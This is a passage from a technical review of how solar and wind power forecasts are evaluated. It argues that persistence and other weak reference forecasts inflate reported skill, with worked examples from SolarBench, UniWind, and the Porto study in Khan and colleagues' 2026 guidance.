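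The 2021 benchmark also included a ramp score. An algorithm splits the forecast and the measurements into straight segments, and the score is the average absolute difference between their slopes. Persistence scored 28.9 W/m² per minute and the networks about 20 to 22, an improvement of 25% to 32%, even though the networks often missed sudden changes.

Smoothing can explain this result. If the slopes of the measurements and of a late copy are independent and normally distributed, the average difference between them is √2 times the average measured slope. For a flat forecast, the average difference equals the average measured slope, which is 29% lower. The networks' improvement in ramp score is therefore about what a flat forecast would achieve.

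The *SolarBench* test is stricter. It counts a measured ramp as forecast only if the predicted change is large enough, in the same direction and within 30% of the measured size. The image-based networks often caught fewer than 5% of ramps. Persistence caught the largest share at most combinations of site and horizon, although the network that also used satellite images did best in Hong Kong.

A single persistence forecast is smooth, but a series of them, each issued for ten minutes ahead, repeats the measurements ten minutes late, including every ramp. Some of these late ramps coincide with real ones. If ramps fill 20% of the time, go up and down equally often, and a third of them happen to be the right size, the series would catch about 3% of ramps by chance. The measure does not penalise false alarms, so persistence can score well without giving any useful warning. The critical success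 index, which counts false alarms, would be about 2% in this example.

### Very short-term wind forecasts in 2025

A nowcast for a wind farm can use measurements from neighbouring farms. Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025), in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, tested this with eight plants in northern New York State, using half of 2018 for training and half for testing. Their linear regression and neural network both used the last three quarter-hourly outputs of all eight plants and a weather-based production forecast issued six hours earlier. The table gives the RMSE, relative to measured output, for one 100 MW plant.

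| Horizon | Persistence | Linear regression | Neural network | Network's skill against persistence | Network's skill against regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.51% | 2.58% | 2.76% | 21% | −7% |
| 1 hour | 9.91% | 7.97% | 8.29% | 16% | −4% |
| 2 hours | 15.51% | 12.12% | 11.69% | 25% | 4% |
| 4 hours | 23.83% | 16.73% | 14.74% | 38% | 12% |

Persistence had the highest error at every horizon, and the regression had the lowest up to an hour ahead. A comparison with persistence alone would have given the network a skill of 21% at 15 minutes, even though the simpler regression had a lower error at that horizon.

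The regression's 26% gain over persistence at 15 minutes is large for such a short horizon, and part of it may come from trends. The error of persistence grew by a factor of 2.8 between 15 minutes and an hour, but it would only have doubled if each quarter-hour's change were independent of the last. A correlation of about 0.5 between successive changes would produce the faster growth, and adding half of the latest change to the persistence forecast would then reduce its RMSE by about 13%. Measurements from the other plants and the weather-based forecast probably supplied most of the remaining gain.

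The study was mainly about missing data. The usual industry practice of filling a gap with the last measured value worked well when one reading was missing but much less well over longer gaps. Gaps also make the reference less accurate. If the latest reading is an hour old, persistence 15 minutes ahead would use a value from 75 minutes earlier, and at this plant its RMSE would be above 9.9% instead of 3.5%. An evaluator should therefore compute the reference from data with the same gaps as the model's input.

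Baggio, Pujol and colleagues (2025), in *Local wind speed forecasting at short time horizons*, forecast wind speed one to six hours ahead at 278 weather stations in south-eastern France. Their neural network combined measurements from each station and its neighbours with forecasts from two French weather models, the regional AROME and the global ARPEGE. The table gives the network's RMSE skill against each reference.

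| Reference | 1 hour ahead | 6 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 6.2% | 45% |
| Linear regression on past wind speeds | 2% | 37% |
| AROME | 37% | 28% |
| ARPEGE | 49% | 41% |

The regression is the most accurate reference up to about three hours ahead, and AROME after that. Against the best reference, the network's skill is 2% one hour ahead and 28% six hours ahead. The regression's skill against persistence is about 4% at one hour and 13% at six hours.

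Baggio and colleagues note that AROME was a weaker reference here than it would be in daily use, because the public dataset contains only the run that starts at midnight. A forecast issued at 18:00 for midnight therefore relied on a weather forecast that was 24 hours old. A network they trained on AROME data alone reduced the raw model's error by about 27%. The full network improved on raw AROME by 28% six hours ahead, so correcting the weather model accounts for nearly all of its gain at that horizon.

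### Networks compared only with one another

Khan and colleagues say that many solar studies compare machine-learning models only with other machine-learning models, and they list this among the causes of unreliable results. The same can happen in wind forecasting. In *UniWind* (July 2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues tested a new network on 24 wind farms, 22 in China and two in Britain. It forecast a full day of output, starting 24 hours after the forecast was issued.

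The comparison included ten other methods trained on each farm's own data. One was a physical power curve, which converts forecast wind speed into output, and two were tree-based models. The other seven were networks, three of which used weather forecasts. The comparison also included three large pre-trained models, but not persistence, climatology, the combined reference or a linear regression.

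Omitting a simple reference forecast does not affect the ranking. UniWind had the lowest average error in all four regions, and its RMSE was 3% to 17% below that of the best competitor. Comparing against the best competitor is a sound way to rank models, but it doesn't show how much better any of them is than a forecast that needs no model.

A constant forecast of half of capacity can serve as a reference without any data from the farms. If output stays between zero and full capacity, this forecast is never wrong by more than 50% of capacity, so its RMSE cannot exceed 50%. Some published forecasts have RMSEs above 50%.

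| Farm | Capacity | Forecast | RMSE | RMSE as share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AH_D, Anhui | 50 MW | Power curve | 25.04 MW | 50.1% |
| Penmanshiel, Scotland | 28.7 MW | Chronos-2, trained on other farms | 14.58 MW | 50.8% |
| SX_E, Shanxi | 20 MW | Chronos-2, trained on other regions | 12.92 MW | 64.6% |

The four networks without future weather data had regional average RMSEs of 32% to 39% of capacity. If output were evenly spread between zero and full power, climatology, which always forecasts the average, would have an RMSE of 29%. The networks may well have been less accurate than climatology, as persistence usually is a day ahead. If so, an improvement over them would mean little, and climatology would be a much stricter reference.

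UniWind had an RMSE of 27.2% of capacity at Penmanshiel and 12.0% at the Shandong farm SD_A. If output were spread evenly between zero and capacity, its skill against climatology would be only 6% at Penmanshiel and 58% at SD_A. The real figures depend on how much each farm's output varied during the test, which the paper does not report. An extra table row with the error of the training-period average would have let readers calculate the actual skill.

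A linear regression on forecast wind speed would have shown how much the more complicated methods add to the weather forecast. Tree-based models came close to UniWind at some farms. At Penmanshiel, the tree-based LightGBM had an RMSE of 8.08 MW, compared with 7.80 MW for UniWind.

The test at each farm covered the last two months of its record, or about 15 to 20 independent weather periods. Xu and colleagues repeated the training from five random starting points and reported that the results varied little. This variation comes from the randomness of training and does not show how the ranking might change in another season.

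### General-purpose models

The three pre-trained models in the UniWind comparison are foundation models for time series. Developers train such a model on many series so that it can forecast a new one with little or no local training. Chronos-2 and Moirai are general-purpose, and WindFM is specific to wind. Xu and colleagues adapted Chronos-2 and Moirai to use weather forecasts, trained them on some wind farms and tested them on four others. UniWind, trained in the same way, had an MAE 12% to 48% lower than the best of the three.

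A new wind farm has no record from which to calculate its own average as a reference forecast. An evaluator could instead use the average output of other farms in the region, as a share of capacity, or a regression fitted to those farms. Either would show whether a large pre-trained model improves on what the farm's owner could predict from neighbouring farms' data.

Khan and colleagues consider the value of foundation models for solar plants unproven. Most of these models make little use of weather forecasts, which supply most of the skill a day ahead. Khan and colleagues also point out that a simple linear model matched or outperformed several transformers on standard long-horizon forecasting benchmarks.

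AI weather models replace the physical equations of conventional models with a network trained on past weather. To test whether one improves a power forecast, an evaluator could convert its wind or irradiance into power with the same method used for a conventional model, and use the conventional result as the reference. Persistence would be too easy to beat a day ahead, so both weather models would show large skill against it. Damped persistence, the baseline in *Long-Range Distillation*, would be a stricter reference than persistence.

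### The November 2026 guidance for solar forecasting

Khan and colleagues' *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, published in November 2026, sets out a workflow intended to prevent such faults. Researchers should keep training and test periods in time order, use the test period only once, compare every model with simple references, and record their data, code and random settings. The workflow also separates forecasting from estimation, because many published "forecasts" calculate a plant's output from weather measured at the same moment, which nobody could know in advance. Such a model would show very high skill against persistence, so the score alone would not reveal the mistake.

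The chapter tests its own advice at the small plant in Porto. Splitting the hours at random gave the Extra Trees model an RMSE of 11.02% of capacity, compared with 11.69% on a later year. The random split raised the model's skill against clear-sky persistence from 49% to 52%. The choice of reference has a far larger effect. The best model's skill is 49% against clear-sky persistence but only 6% against a linear regression that uses the same 21 inputs and has an RMSE of 12.32%.

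Comparing the machine-learning models only with one another would not have shown either figure. The seven best were within 0.21 percentage points of each other. Replacing six weather variables with the full set of 21 made a larger difference, reducing the error of Extra Trees by 2.8 points.

The guidance corrects the omission of simple references, but its main skill score still uses a weak one, clear-sky persistence. In Porto, assuming a cloudless sky every hour was more accurate, with an RMSE of 20.48% against 22.74%. The chapter does not include the combined reference. Applied to the errors of persistence and climatology, the stationary formulas give a correlation of about 0.15 for the clear-sky index over 48 hours and an RMSE of about 17.2% for the combined reference. Against that reference, the best model's skill would be 33%, the same as against climatology. Readers can make this correction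 themselves because Khan and colleagues publish the error of each reference and use open data.

The workflow was designed around a day-ahead forecast and doesn't include the timing tests that Paletta and colleagues used. A researcher could follow every step for a nowcast and still publish a smooth forecast that reacts late. Adding the late and early parts of the time distortion, and a ramp measure that counts false alarms, would fill this gap.

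Khan and colleagues also recommend reporting errors by sky condition. In Porto, the error of Extra Trees was 42% to 53% lower than that of clear-sky persistence in clear, partly cloudy and overcast hours. Extra Trees forecast too little power in clear hours and too much in overcast ones, but the researchers point out that part of this bias comes from sorting the hours by the output that followed. Suppose clear-sky indices of 0.2 and 0.9 are equally likely and a forecaster gives the mean, 0.55. The forecast is unbiased, but it will look 0.35 too high in the hours that turn out overcast and 0.35 too low in the clear ones. Nowcast evaluators can avoid this by using photographs taken before the forecast to sort the cases, as *SolarBench* does.
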